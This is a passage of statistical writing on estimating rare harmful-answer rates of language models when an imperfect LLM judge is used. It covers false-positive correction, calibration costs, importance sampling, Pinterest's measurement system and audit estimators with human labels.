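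A revised version of the preprint added validation data, bringing the total to 16 false positives in 3,324 samples. If f is constant, its upper limit falls to about 0.8% and a prevalence near zero is no longer plausible. But the samples came from 13 sources with differing false-positive rates. Seven sources, with 2,412 samples, had no false positives. The other six had 16 in 912, or 1.75%, which is above the survey's raw positive rate. The largest source had none in 1,102, which would happen about once in 200 times if the rate were 0.48% everywhere.

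Gelman and Carpenter therefore also fitted a model in which the error rates vary between sources. The relevant false-positive rate is then the one among the people surveyed, which could resemble that of either group. They concluded that the intervals were too wide to evaluate the claims about unreported infections. The survey had also recruited volunteers through Facebook, and people who suspected they had been infected may have been more eager to take part, a bias that correcting for test errors cannot remove.

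### Confidence intervals for a corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, bring the correction to language-model judges. The evaluator collects a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled, estimates r and f from it, and puts them into the formula. If the set contains N₀ harmless and N₁ harmful answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

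[Var(θ̂_J) + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/N₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/N₁] / (r − f)²

The three terms come from the judged rate, the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. For ordinary random samples, the first term is θ_J(1 − θ_J)/n. For importance sampling, it must be replaced by the variance of the importance-sampling estimate, which is nearly twice as large in the running example.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, using 1,000 judged items and 200 calibration items. They estimated the rate of correct answers rather than harmful ones, and varied the true rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Over 10,000 repetitions, confidence intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

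They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. The intervals were on average 18 to 27 percentage points wide, depending on the model, which is usable for a win rate but too wide for a rate of one in ten thousand.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example labels 2,000 harmless and 200 harmful answers, and the judge makes the expected number of mistakes on each set. Even if the judged rate is known exactly, the 95% interval for the harmful rate runs from 0 to 0.0014. The interval includes both the true rate of 0.0001 and the uncorrected rate of 0.00109, so the evaluator has learned little. The lower end is 0 because Lee and colleagues cut off negative values.

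The corrected rate can even have a larger mean squared error than the raw one, as Matthias Greiner showed in 2003 and Fiedler (2026) recalls in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In the running example, this happens when the calibration set has fewer than about 1,300 harmless answers.

### The cost of measuring the false-positive rate

To estimate θ with a relative error of 20%, the standard deviation of the corrected rate must be no more than 0.00002. Suppose again that the judged rate and the sensitivity are known exactly. The number of harmless answers to label is then

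N₀ = f(1 − f)/[0.00002 × (r − f)]² ≈ 3.1 million

Labelling the target model's answers directly, without a judge, takes 250,000 labels for the same precision. The correction therefore requires twelve times as much human work as the direct labelling it was meant to replace. Estimating sensitivity takes much less work, since 100 labelled harmful answers are enough to estimate it within about 3%.

The ratio of the two costs is approximately f/(θr²), so correction saves labels only if f is below about 0.8 times the true rate.

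| False-positive rate | Judged rate | Harmless answers to label | Relative to direct labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00109 | 3.1 million | 12 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.00019 | 309,000 | 1.2 times |
| 0.00002 | 0.00011 | 62,000 | a quarter |

In the last row, the judged rate is already within 10% of the true rate, so the correction is practical only where it is hardly needed.

People could avoid most of this labelling by reading only the answers the judge flags, since only those can be false alarms and nearly all of the target model's answers are harmless. The judge would flag about 3,400 of 3.1 million answers. But with those labels, an evaluator would also know how many flags are correct and would no longer need f. An evaluator who knew the sensitivity could run the judge on 278,000 answers from the target model and have people read the 300 or so it flags. They would find about 25 harmful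 answers, enough for a relative error of 20%.

### What the judge adds to random human labels

If people label a random sample of the target model's answers, those labels can be used to estimate both how often the judge errs and how often the answers are harmful. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses only the error rates from this sample. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the correction is less precise in large samples than prediction-powered estimates, which use the human labels directly and add the judge's verdicts to reduce noise. In their simulations, the correction also had more bias in finite samples and less efficient confidence intervals.

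Chen and colleagues also derive the smallest variance that any such combination can achieve. With unlimited judged answers, it is the variance from human labels alone, reduced by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the verdict and the true label. That fraction is only 0.074 in the running example, because eleven in twelve flags are wrong. The best such combination would therefore need about 231,000 random human labels instead of 250,000, or 7% fewer.

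The correction is inefficient, but because it ignores how common harm is in the calibration set, it still works if harm is more common there than among the answers being evaluated. Lee and colleagues simulated this by varying the true rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75% while keeping it at 50% in the test set. The Rogan–Gladen correction was the only method they compared that remained unbiased. The simulation kept r and f the same in both sets, an assumption that Lee and colleagues list among their limitations. If it holds, the correction seems well suited to importance sampling, where the proposal makes harm common on purpose.

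### Testing a rate against a limit

Sometimes the evaluator needs only to show that the true rate is below a limit L. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert this into a limit on the judged rate:

L_J = f + (r − f)L

They then lower the limit to allow for sampling error. For a 5% risk of approving a model that exceeds L, the judged rate must be below

L_J − 1.645 √[L_J(1 − L_J)/n + L² r(1 − r)/N₁ + (1 − L)² f(1 − f)/N₀]

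With fewer calibration labels, the terms under the root grow and the test becomes harder to pass. The test assumes that r and f are the same in the calibration set and the larger judged set.

According to the abstract, the method controls this risk in finite samples, but the theorem adds an error term that disappears only as all the samples grow, including the sample of labelled harmful answers. When failures are rare, that sample may contain one answer or none. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be less accurate for rare failures.

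Their synthetic test used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts. The method approved safe models more often than human labels alone did when the judge had high sensitivity and a low false-positive rate, but less often when the judge was weaker. Tests on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of a chatbot's answers showed the same pattern. The test would always do better with the true r and f than with estimates, and the gap was large in their experiments.

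If the limit on the harm rate is 0.001, the running example's model is ten times safer than required, but it can still fail. With 100 labelled harmless answers, there is a 90% chance that the judge raises no false alarms, in which case the estimate of its false-alarm rate, f, is zero. Even with the right sensitivity, the limit on the judged rate is then 0.0009, and the model fails because its judged rate is 0.00109.

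More labels improve the test based on the judge, but labelling the target model's answers directly takes fewer labels. If people label about 3,000 of those answers and find none harmful, that alone shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001. This model would pass that direct test 74% of the time. For it to pass as often, the test based on the judge would need about 8,000 labelled harmless answers and a very large judged sample.

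### Limits on how bad the judge can be

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026) try to get more from a small calibration set by ruling out implausible error rates. They estimate θ, r and f together, choosing the values that make the human labels and the judge's verdicts most probable, but limit r and f to 75% credible intervals computed from the same human labels. These limits add a little bias but reduce variance.

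On toxic comments and chatbot safety, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that groups the answers by the judge's confidence and uses separate error rates for each group reduced that error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. In the synthetic tests, failure rates were between 40% and 60%, sensitivities between 0.85 and 0.95, and false-positive rates between 0.05 and 0.15.

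Shen and colleagues warn that when failures are rare, most of the error in the estimate comes from a wrong value for f. In their formulas, an error in f changes the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in r, which is about 10,000 times as much in the running example. The credible interval for f is also wide, running from 0.0006 to 0.0036 after one false alarm among 1,000 harmless answers. A judged rate of 0.00109 is then compatible with any true rate from 0 to 0.0005, so the bounds rule out few rates of interest.

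### Error rates from another model's answers

A calibration set is expensive, and an evaluator may want to reuse it for the next model. Fiedler works out the resulting bias. If the judge's error rates on the new model's answers are r and f, but the evaluator uses r′ and f′ from an older model, the corrected rate is wrong by

[θ(r − r′) + (1 − θ)(f − f′)]/(r′ − f′)

Fiedler tested this on exam questions, where the event is again a correct answer and the models' accuracies in maths, biology and law ranged from 31% to 77%. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When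 Fiedler measured the error rates separately for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

Fiedler recommends reporting the difference r − f for each model as a warning sign. A value near 0 makes any correction unreliable, and two models with different values should not share a calibration set. Both signs were clearly visible in biology but neither was in maths, where the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

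At low rates, these checks can miss a small change in f that ruins the estimate. The running example's judge has r − f = 0.899, higher than any judge's in Fiedler's tests. Suppose f is 0.001 on the old model's answers and 0.0012 on the new one's. Then r − f barely changes, and no calibration set of ordinary size would reveal the change in f, but the corrected rate would be 0.00032, more than three times the true rate.

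### Error rates measured on the proposal's answers

Importance sampling creates the same difficulty within a single evaluation. The formula needs f for the target model, but the proposal's answers are the natural ones to label, because they have already been collected and half of them are harmful. If the judge's error depends on the input, f can be very different for the proposal and the target model.

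Suppose 1% of the target model's harmless answers are borderline, for example because they discuss a dangerous topic without giving usable instructions. The judge flags borderline answers 10% of the time and never flags other harmless answers. The false-positive rate is then 0.001, as before, and the judged rate is still 0.00109.

Steering a model towards harm is likely to produce many such near misses. If half of the proposal's harmless answers are borderline, the judge flags 5% of its harmless answers. Using 0.05 for f gives a corrected rate of

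(0.00109 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) ≈ −0.058

The negative estimate is impossible, so it at least signals a problem. But evaluators usually replace negative values with zero, and would then report that the model is never harmful.

The weighted judged rate is correct here, because each borderline answer has a weight of about 0.04 and each ordinary harmless one a weight of about 4. It is also more precise than before, because the false alarms in 10,000 draws are now about 250 with small weights instead of five with large ones. Its relative error falls from 41% to about 6%. The mistake is combining a weighted judged rate with an unweighted false-positive rate.

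Sensitivity can change too, for instance if the proposal's harmful answers are more blatant than the target model's. The effect is much smaller. Using 0.95 for r when the right value is 0.9 lowers the corrected rate by about 5%.

### Weighting the calibration set

The remedy for the bias is to weight the calibration answers in the same way as the rest. Over the labelled harmless answers, the estimate is

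f̂ = Σ w(xᵢ)Jᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

which converges to the target model's f. With half of the harmless answers borderline, it converges to 0.001, and the corrected rate is right again.

The increase in variance depends on which answers the judge gets wrong. The table gives the number of labelled harmless answers needed for a relative error of 20% in θ, assuming everything else is known. The last row is for a proposal that either refuses outright or complies in full, so borderline answers are a hundred times rarer among its harmless answers than among the target model's.

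| Source of the calibration answers | Borderline share of harmless answers | False-positive rate, unweighted | Corrected rate without weighting | Labels needed with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 1% | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 3.1 million |
| Proposal with many near misses | 50% | 0.05 | −0.058 | 68,000 |
| Proposal with few near misses | 0.01% | 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 310 million |

Weighting reduces the number of labels needed in the second row because the proposal concentrates on the answers the judge misclassifies. In the third row, a calibration set of 1,000 harmless answers would probably contain no borderline ones, so even the weighted estimate of f would usually be zero. The corrected rate would then be about twelve times too high, and no negative value would reveal the error.

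The reduction in labels in the second row also depends on the judge never flagging ordinary harmless answers. If it flagged all harmless answers at the same rate, 0.001, weighting the same calibration set would double the number of labels needed to about 6 million, because half of them would go to borderline answers, which make up only 1% of the target model's harmless output. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.00002 on ordinary answers would contribute a fifth of the true rate, and ruling that out would take about 150,000 ordinary answers with no false alarms.

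Lee and colleagues also suggest estimating the error rates separately for each kind of answer, and Shen and colleagues do this in their grouped version. In this example, an evaluator who could recognise borderline answers would find a false-positive rate of 0.1 for them and zero for the rest, whichever model wrote them. The evaluator could then combine the two rates, weighting each by the target model's proportion of that kind of answer. This works only if the answers are grouped by whatever causes the judge's errors. Grouping by length would not help if the errors depended on topic.

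Even 68,000 labels is far more than would be needed to estimate the rate directly from human labels, without the correction. In the running example, 25 labelled draws from the proposal are enough to estimate the true rate with a relative error of 20%. Uneven weights would raise that number, but the judge's false-positive rate would not affect it.

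## Human checks on a weighted sample: Pinterest's measurement and the audit estimator

An evaluator can use human labels to correct a weighted estimate without first estimating the judge's error rates. People check a random subset of the judged answers, and the evaluator scales up the mistakes they find to account for those in the unchecked answers. This works for any pattern of judge error, but it cannot reveal harmful answers that the proposal never produced. Pinterest already runs a system with nearly all the parts this requires.

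### Pinterest's daily measurement

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of each day's views that go to content breaking a given rule. If item j has C_j views and a true label Y_j, equal to 1 for a violation, the quantity is

θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

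This is the true rate again, with an item's share of views in the place of p(x).

Violations are rare, so the system favours items that look risky. Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score s_j, and the probability of drawing the item is

q_j ∝ C_j^ν (s_j^γ + ε)

The settings ν and γ control how much views and risk affect an item's chance of being sampled, and the small constant ε gives every viewed item some chance. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the system samples by views alone, which is brute-force sampling. With both set to 1, it favours risky items. New items without a score get the day's median score, so they can still be sampled.

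A language model that reads both images and text then labels each sampled item. The estimate is

θ̂_J = Σ uᵢJᵢ / Σ uᵢ, where uᵢ = Cᵢ/qᵢ

The factor uᵢ is proportional to the importance weight. For large samples the variance is approximately

Σ uᵢ²(Jᵢ − θ̂_J)² / (Σ uᵢ)²

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. When both settings are 1, uᵢ is proportional to 1/(sᵢ + ε), so a flag on an item with a risk score of 0.01 counts about 90 times as much as a flag on one with a score of 0.9. Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted items can dominate the estimate when violations are very rare. Pinterest stores the sampled items so that staff can look them up.

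Pinterest's dashboards also show the usual effective sample size, the width of the interval and the share of items flagged. Dobi and colleagues suggest a planning rule in which the relative error is about 1/√(θ × effective sample size), where θ is the rate being estimated. In the running example, the rule gives 43% for the judged rate, close to the actual 41%, because most of the judged rate comes from false alarms, which have typical weights. For the true rate it gives 141%, although the error with true labels would be only 1%, because the rule doesn't account for the tiny weights of the harmful answers.

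Over a year of daily runs, the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 for three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. These factors don't measure precision, which also depends on the weights of the flagged items. If the weights were equal, eleven times as many flags would cut the variance about elevenfold, but a few flags on items with low risk scores, which carry large weights, could cancel much of that reduction. The evidence for narrower intervals comes from a simulation of 300,000 items in which 0.5% break the rule, and it uses true labels, so it has no false alarms.

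Dobi and colleagues keep the actual rates confidential, but they say that 10,000 labels a day let Pinterest detect a 5% week-to-week change in one policy area. By their formula, that requires roughly 900 flagged items in each day's sample. With elevenfold enrichment, the judged rate would then be closer to 1% of views than to 0.01%, although the published settings are only representative.

At a rate near 1%, the judge's false alarms matter less than in the running example. On items that policy specialists had labelled, the language model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, and its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was within about 0.5%. Both are relative differences, and without the scores themselves they do not usefully limit the false-positive rate. Using the model cut labelling costs more than tenfold and labelling time about fifteenfold.

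The paper describes the Rogan–Gladen correction as optional, and Pinterest leaves its main figure uncorrected for simplicity. Instead, Pinterest monitors the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. People label a random subset of each day's sample, and staff retest the judge on new sets of specialist labels.

This is sensible for following a trend, provided that violations are fairly common and the error rates stay constant. When violations are rare, false alarms can hide the trend. If the true rate in the running example halved, the judged rate would fall by only 4%, less than the 5% to 6.5% change that Pinterest can typically detect. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.001 to 0.0011 would increase the judged rate by 9% and look like a rise in harm. Pinterest collects human labels for monitoring, and using them in the estimate could remove both problems.

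### The audit estimator

Let Aᵢ equal 1 if people check answer i and 0 if they don't, and let aᵢ be the probability that they check it. Writing Yᵢ for the true label Y(xᵢ), the audit estimator is

θ̂_A = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) [Jᵢ + (Aᵢ/aᵢ)(Yᵢ − Jᵢ)]

An unaudited answer contributes its weight times the judge's verdict. An audited answer also contributes a correction, which is zero if the judge was right, negative for a false alarm and positive for a miss. Dividing the correction by aᵢ scales it up, so if people check one answer in ten, each mistake they find counts ten times.

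To prove that the estimator is unbiased, fix an answer and the verdict on it. The evaluator may use both in choosing aᵢ, but a random draw then decides whether people check the answer. Aᵢ therefore has mean aᵢ whatever the true label is, and Aᵢ/aᵢ has mean 1. The expected value of the bracket is

Jᵢ + (Yᵢ − Jᵢ) = Yᵢ

The verdict cancels, so each term has expected value w(x)Y(x). The average of this value over answers from the proposal is θ, as in importance sampling with true labels.

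The flagging probability m(x) does not appear in the proof, so the result holds whether the judge's errors are random or systematic, constant or input-dependent. The estimate would be unbiased even if the judge flagged everything, although the audit would have to be very large.

The proof needs every aᵢ to be known and positive. An audit in which staff pick suspicious-looking answers by hand fails this requirement, because nobody knows each answer's probability of being picked. The proposal must also be able to produce every harmful answer. It no longer has to cover the harmless answers that the judge flags, as it did for convergence to the judged rate, because false alarms do not affect this limit.

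### Which answers to audit

The random choice of answers to check adds variance. Since Aᵢ/aᵢ has variance 1/aᵢ − 1, the total is

Var(θ̂_A) = (1/n) { Var_q[wY] + E_q[w²(Y − J)²(1/a − 1)] }

The first term is the variance of importance sampling with true labels. The second comes from leaving some answers unchecked, and only answers with wrong verdicts add to it.

Let v be the probability that a verdict is wrong, given everything the evaluator knows before the audit. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

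(E_q[w√v])² ≤ E_q[w²v/a] · E_q[a]

The budget fixes the last factor, the share of answers that people check. The two sides are equal when a is proportional to w√v, so the best rule audits each answer with probability proportional to its weight times the judge's expected root-mean-square error, which is √v for a yes/no verdict. Because no probability can exceed 1, the evaluator always checks the answers with the largest products and applies the rule to the rest.

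Suppose one unflagged answer has a weight of 0.0002 and a one-in-ten chance of being harmful, and another has a weight of 2 and a one-in-100,000 chance. The verdict on the second is 10,000 times less likely to be wrong, but because of the square root, the rule gives that answer a hundred times the audit probability of the first.

### From survey sampling to language-model judges

Survey statisticians call this design two-phase sampling, in which they take a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a random part of it. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the division by a selection probability to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). They also describe the audit rule as a form of Neyman allocation, which takes more measurements where the outcome is more uncertain.

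Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to machine-learning predictions in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their method gives valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients without assuming anything about the system that makes the predictions. More accurate predictions make the intervals narrower. For an average, their estimator is essentially the audit estimator with every weight equal to 1 and the same audit probability for every item.

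Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a similar correction for social scientists in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. They call it design-based supervised learning because its guarantee comes from the design of the audit, which gives each document a known, positive probability of being selected. They also replace the raw verdict with a model's prediction of the human label. The model is trained on audited documents, and to avoid overfitting, they predict each document's label with a model trained on other documents. Chen and colleagues sketch an estimator of the same form for judge errors that depend on the input.

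Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 sets of texts, with 100 human labels for each. In this table, "error" is the root-mean-square error in percentage points, and the coverage figures are for 95% intervals.

| Task | Accuracy of the model's labels | Bias of the model's labels | Coverage, model's labels | Coverage, corrected | Error, human labels only | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
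| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 points | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 points | 0% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The correction removed the bias in both cases, even though the model's toxicity labels were barely better than guesses. Using the model's labels was equivalent to having about a third more human labels for misinformation, but only about 4% more for toxicity.

Neither method includes a rule for choosing which items people check. Zrnic and Candès (2024) added one in *Active Statistical Inference*, which makes the probability of auditing an item proportional to a model's estimate of its own error. On a survey about the 2020 US presidential election, this rule needed about 25% fewer responses than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. In a study of age and income, it needed over 60% fewer. In that study, the rule multiplies the expected error by a factor for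 each person's influence on the regression coefficient. This factor plays the same role as w(x) in the audit estimator.

The savings disappear if the model is wrong about where it errs. When it reports near-certainty about an item it has misjudged, the audit probability is tiny and the correction is enormous on the rare occasions when people check. Zrnic and Candès found that targeted checks could do worse than uniform ones when they trained the model on only ten responses. They recommend mixing the two:

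a = (1 − τ) a_targeted + τ a_uniform

where τ is between 0 and 1. Later papers disagree about how much targeting is worthwhile:

- Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture that minimises the variance under the worst plausible errors in the model's self-assessment. On election data with a poorly trained model, their method beat both uniform and fully targeted checks.
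- Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the election experiment with several values of τ. Uniform checks gave slightly narrower intervals than the default mixture of one half, and results on three other data sets were similar.
- Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn the audit rule from the data, because noisy uncertainty scores make the original method brittle.

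Gao and colleagues' method for auditing language-model judges learns from earlier audits how uncertain the human label is for each kind of item, and it keeps every audit probability at or above a fixed minimum. Its intervals remain valid even if the evaluator watches the results and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. When they measured how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human voters on Chatbot Arena, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best alternative, from Li and colleagues, needed about 1,100.

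In a simulation with three judges, Gao and colleagues also tried auditing the items on which the judges disagreed most, but this did markedly worse than uniform auditing. A mistake that all three judges share produces no disagreement, so this method doesn't pick it out. The intervals stayed valid when all the judges failed on the same 8% of items, because validity comes from the random audits.

Some auditing remains necessary however good the judge becomes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, prove that ranking language models reliably requires continuing to sample some human preferences at random, unless the judge is perfect. Similarly, the audit estimator's variance grows without bound if aᵢ approaches zero for answers on which the judge may be wrong.

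Most of these experiments estimated fairly common outcomes, with rates often around one half. When items count equally in an average, the evaluator can only choose which ones to check by guessing where the judge is likely to be wrong. With importance sampling, the evaluator also knows every item's weight exactly. The weights in the running example differ by a factor of 10,000, so they affect the audit rule more than the guesses about the judge's errors do, and they are also more reliable.

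### The running example with 605 labels

Suppose the evaluator draws 10,000 answers and the judge flags 4,505 of them. Five of the flagged answers have weights of about 2. People check all five, a random 100 of the other 4,500 flagged answers, and a random 500 of the 5,495 unflagged ones, so the audit probabilities are 1, 100/4,500 and 500/5,495.

| Answers | Number drawn | Number audited | Weighted sum from the judge alone | Weighted sum after the audit |
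|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, weight about 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Flagged, weight 0.0002 | 4,500 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unflagged | 5,495 | 500 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 605 | 10.9 | 1.0 |

The five heavy flags are false alarms, so their corrections cancel them exactly. The 100 lighter flags are all correct. Among the 500 unflagged answers, people find about 45 harmful ones. Each represents 11 unflagged answers and has a weight of 0.0002, so together they add 0.1, bringing the total to 1.0. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.0001, the true rate.

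The relative error is about 1.7%, and the audit of unflagged answers contributes the most to it. Up to 3% of the lighter flags could also be false alarms, even though a sample of 100 contained none. The judge alone gave a value eleven times too high, with a relative error of 41% around that value. Without a judge, labelling 605 answers from the proposal would give a relative error of 4%, and matching 1.7% would take about 3,500 labels, so the judge is useful despite its false alarms.

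This depends on checking every heavy flag. If people checked a uniform random 605 of the 10,000 answers, about 73% of audits would include none of the five false alarms, and the estimate would be about 0.0011. Most of the others would include one, which is scaled up by 16.5, and the estimate would be about −0.0022. The estimator would still be unbiased, but its relative error would be about 1,800%, far worse than with no judge.

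In practice the weights vary continuously, and the evaluator would check every flagged answer above some weight. Some harmful answers would also have heavy weights, and those are much harder to deal with.

### Harmful answers that the proposal misses

Suppose the evaluator builds the proposal by steering the target model away from refusals. Answers that comply from the first sentence have probability 0.00005 under the target model, which is half of the harmful probability, and the proposal produces them half the time. The other half of the harmful probability lies in answers that begin with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway. Steering doesn't favour these, so, like harmless answers, they are about half as likely under the proposal as under the target model and have a weight of about 2.

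A draw from the proposal is one of these neglected answers with probability 0.000025. The chance that 10,000 draws include none is

(1 − 0.000025)^10,000 ≈ 78%

In those runs the audit works perfectly, with people removing the heavily weighted false alarms and finding the sampled harmful answers that the judge missed. The estimate is still only 0.00005, half the true rate, with a 95% interval of about 0.000048 to 0.000052. More human labels on the same sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, because the missing harmful answers were never sampled.

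The estimator is still unbiased, because high estimates from some runs that contain a neglected answer offset the low estimates from other runs. If a run contains one neglected answer and the judge flags it, people confirm it and the estimate rises to 0.00025. If the judge passes it and it is among the 500 unflagged answers in the audit, the estimate is about 0.002. Across all possible runs, the standard error is about 0.00014, more than a hundred times the standard error calculated from a typical run.

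The problem gets worse if steering suppresses these answers. If steering made them a tenth as likely as they are under the target model, 95% of runs would contain none.

### Mixing, several proposals and upper limits

Mixing in draws from the target model does not solve this problem. The running example's proposal is already equivalent to an even mixture of the target model and a source of favoured harmful answers, yet it produces the neglected answers no more often than a brute-force sample of 5,000 does.

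A larger brute-force sample can serve as a check because judge calls are cheap compared with human labels. About 67,000 draws from the target model would have a 95% chance of including at least one neglected answer that the judge flags. The judge would flag about 73 draws in total, few enough for people to read them all. Finding a neglected answer among them would show that the proposal is missing something, though measuring how much it misses would take far more draws.

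Pinterest makes a similar comparison when it updates its risk model, checking that the estimates from the old and new scores agree within sampling error. It can also compare them with an estimate from sampling by views alone. At a rate near 1%, a views-only sample of 10,000 contains about a hundred flagged items, which is enough for a meaningful comparison. At a true rate of 0.0001, the same sample contains about one real violation, which is too few for one.

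The evaluator can also draw from several proposals. If a share c_k of the answers comes from proposal q_k, the weight of each answer is

w(x) = p(x) / Σ c_k q_k(x)

whichever proposal produced it. Suppose a second proposal favours answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. With 5,000 draws from each, both kinds of harmful answer become common, each with a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate returns to 0.0001.

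Comparing separate estimates from the two proposals would be misleading. Each estimate would usually cover a different half of the harm and come out at 0.00005, so the two would seem to confirm each other. A better test is to compute the weights of the second proposal's harmful answers under the first. If an answer has a weight near 2, while the first proposal's own harmful answers have weights near 0.0001, the first proposal is undersampling that kind of answer. The same test works on harmful answers from any source, such as user reports or manual testing, as long as the evaluator can compute both probabilities. But using several proposals helps only if one of them makes the undersampled kind of answer more likely, and nobody can list every kind in advance.

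An upper limit covers the kinds that nobody thought of. Suppose no weight can exceed W, and take any fixed set of answers with total probability s under the target model. Each draw from the proposal falls in the set with probability at least s/W, so the chance that n draws all miss it is at most

(1 − s/W)^n

This drops below 5% once s exceeds about 3W/n. With W = 2 and 10,000 draws, the limit on harm that the sample missed entirely is 0.0006. It rises to about 0.0007 if the judge's sensitivity on such answers is 0.9, because the judge could fail to flag a neglected answer that was sampled. A report of "0.00005 in the favoured answers, and at most about 0.0007 elsewhere" would be much less precise than the narrow interval, but it would include the true rate.

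The limit is useful only if the cap on the weights, W, is low. For the blended proposal that writes ten tokens before switching to the target model, W is 1,024. With 1,000 draws, as in the main test by Angell and colleagues, the formula gives a limit of about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Blending once per answer instead of at every token would reduce W to 2 and the limit to 0.006.

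### When the labellers are wrong

The audit estimator treats human labels as the truth. Egami and colleagues warn that their method can be sensitive to errors in these labels, which occur even in well-known test sets. They also warn that accurate labels may be impossible to get in some settings. If labelers make mistakes, the estimate converges to the rate at which they would call the target model's answers harmful.

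Human false alarms then have the same effect as the judge's. About 455 of the 500 unflagged answers in the audit are harmless and have weights near 2. If people wrongly call one harmless answer in a thousand harmful, about 37% of audits will contain at least one such mistake. Each mistake adds 2 × 11/10,000, or 0.0022, to the estimate, 22 times the true rate. Misses change the estimate far less. If people overlook 5% of harmful answers, the estimate falls by about 5%.

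If readers make mistakes independently, having a second person read each heavily weighted answer labeled harmful prevents most of this damage, and few answers would need a second reading. The second reader should not see the first label or the judge's verdict, since either could influence the decision. A second reading does not help with borderline answers that most people would misjudge in the same way. Those require a more precise definition of harm or a more expert reader.
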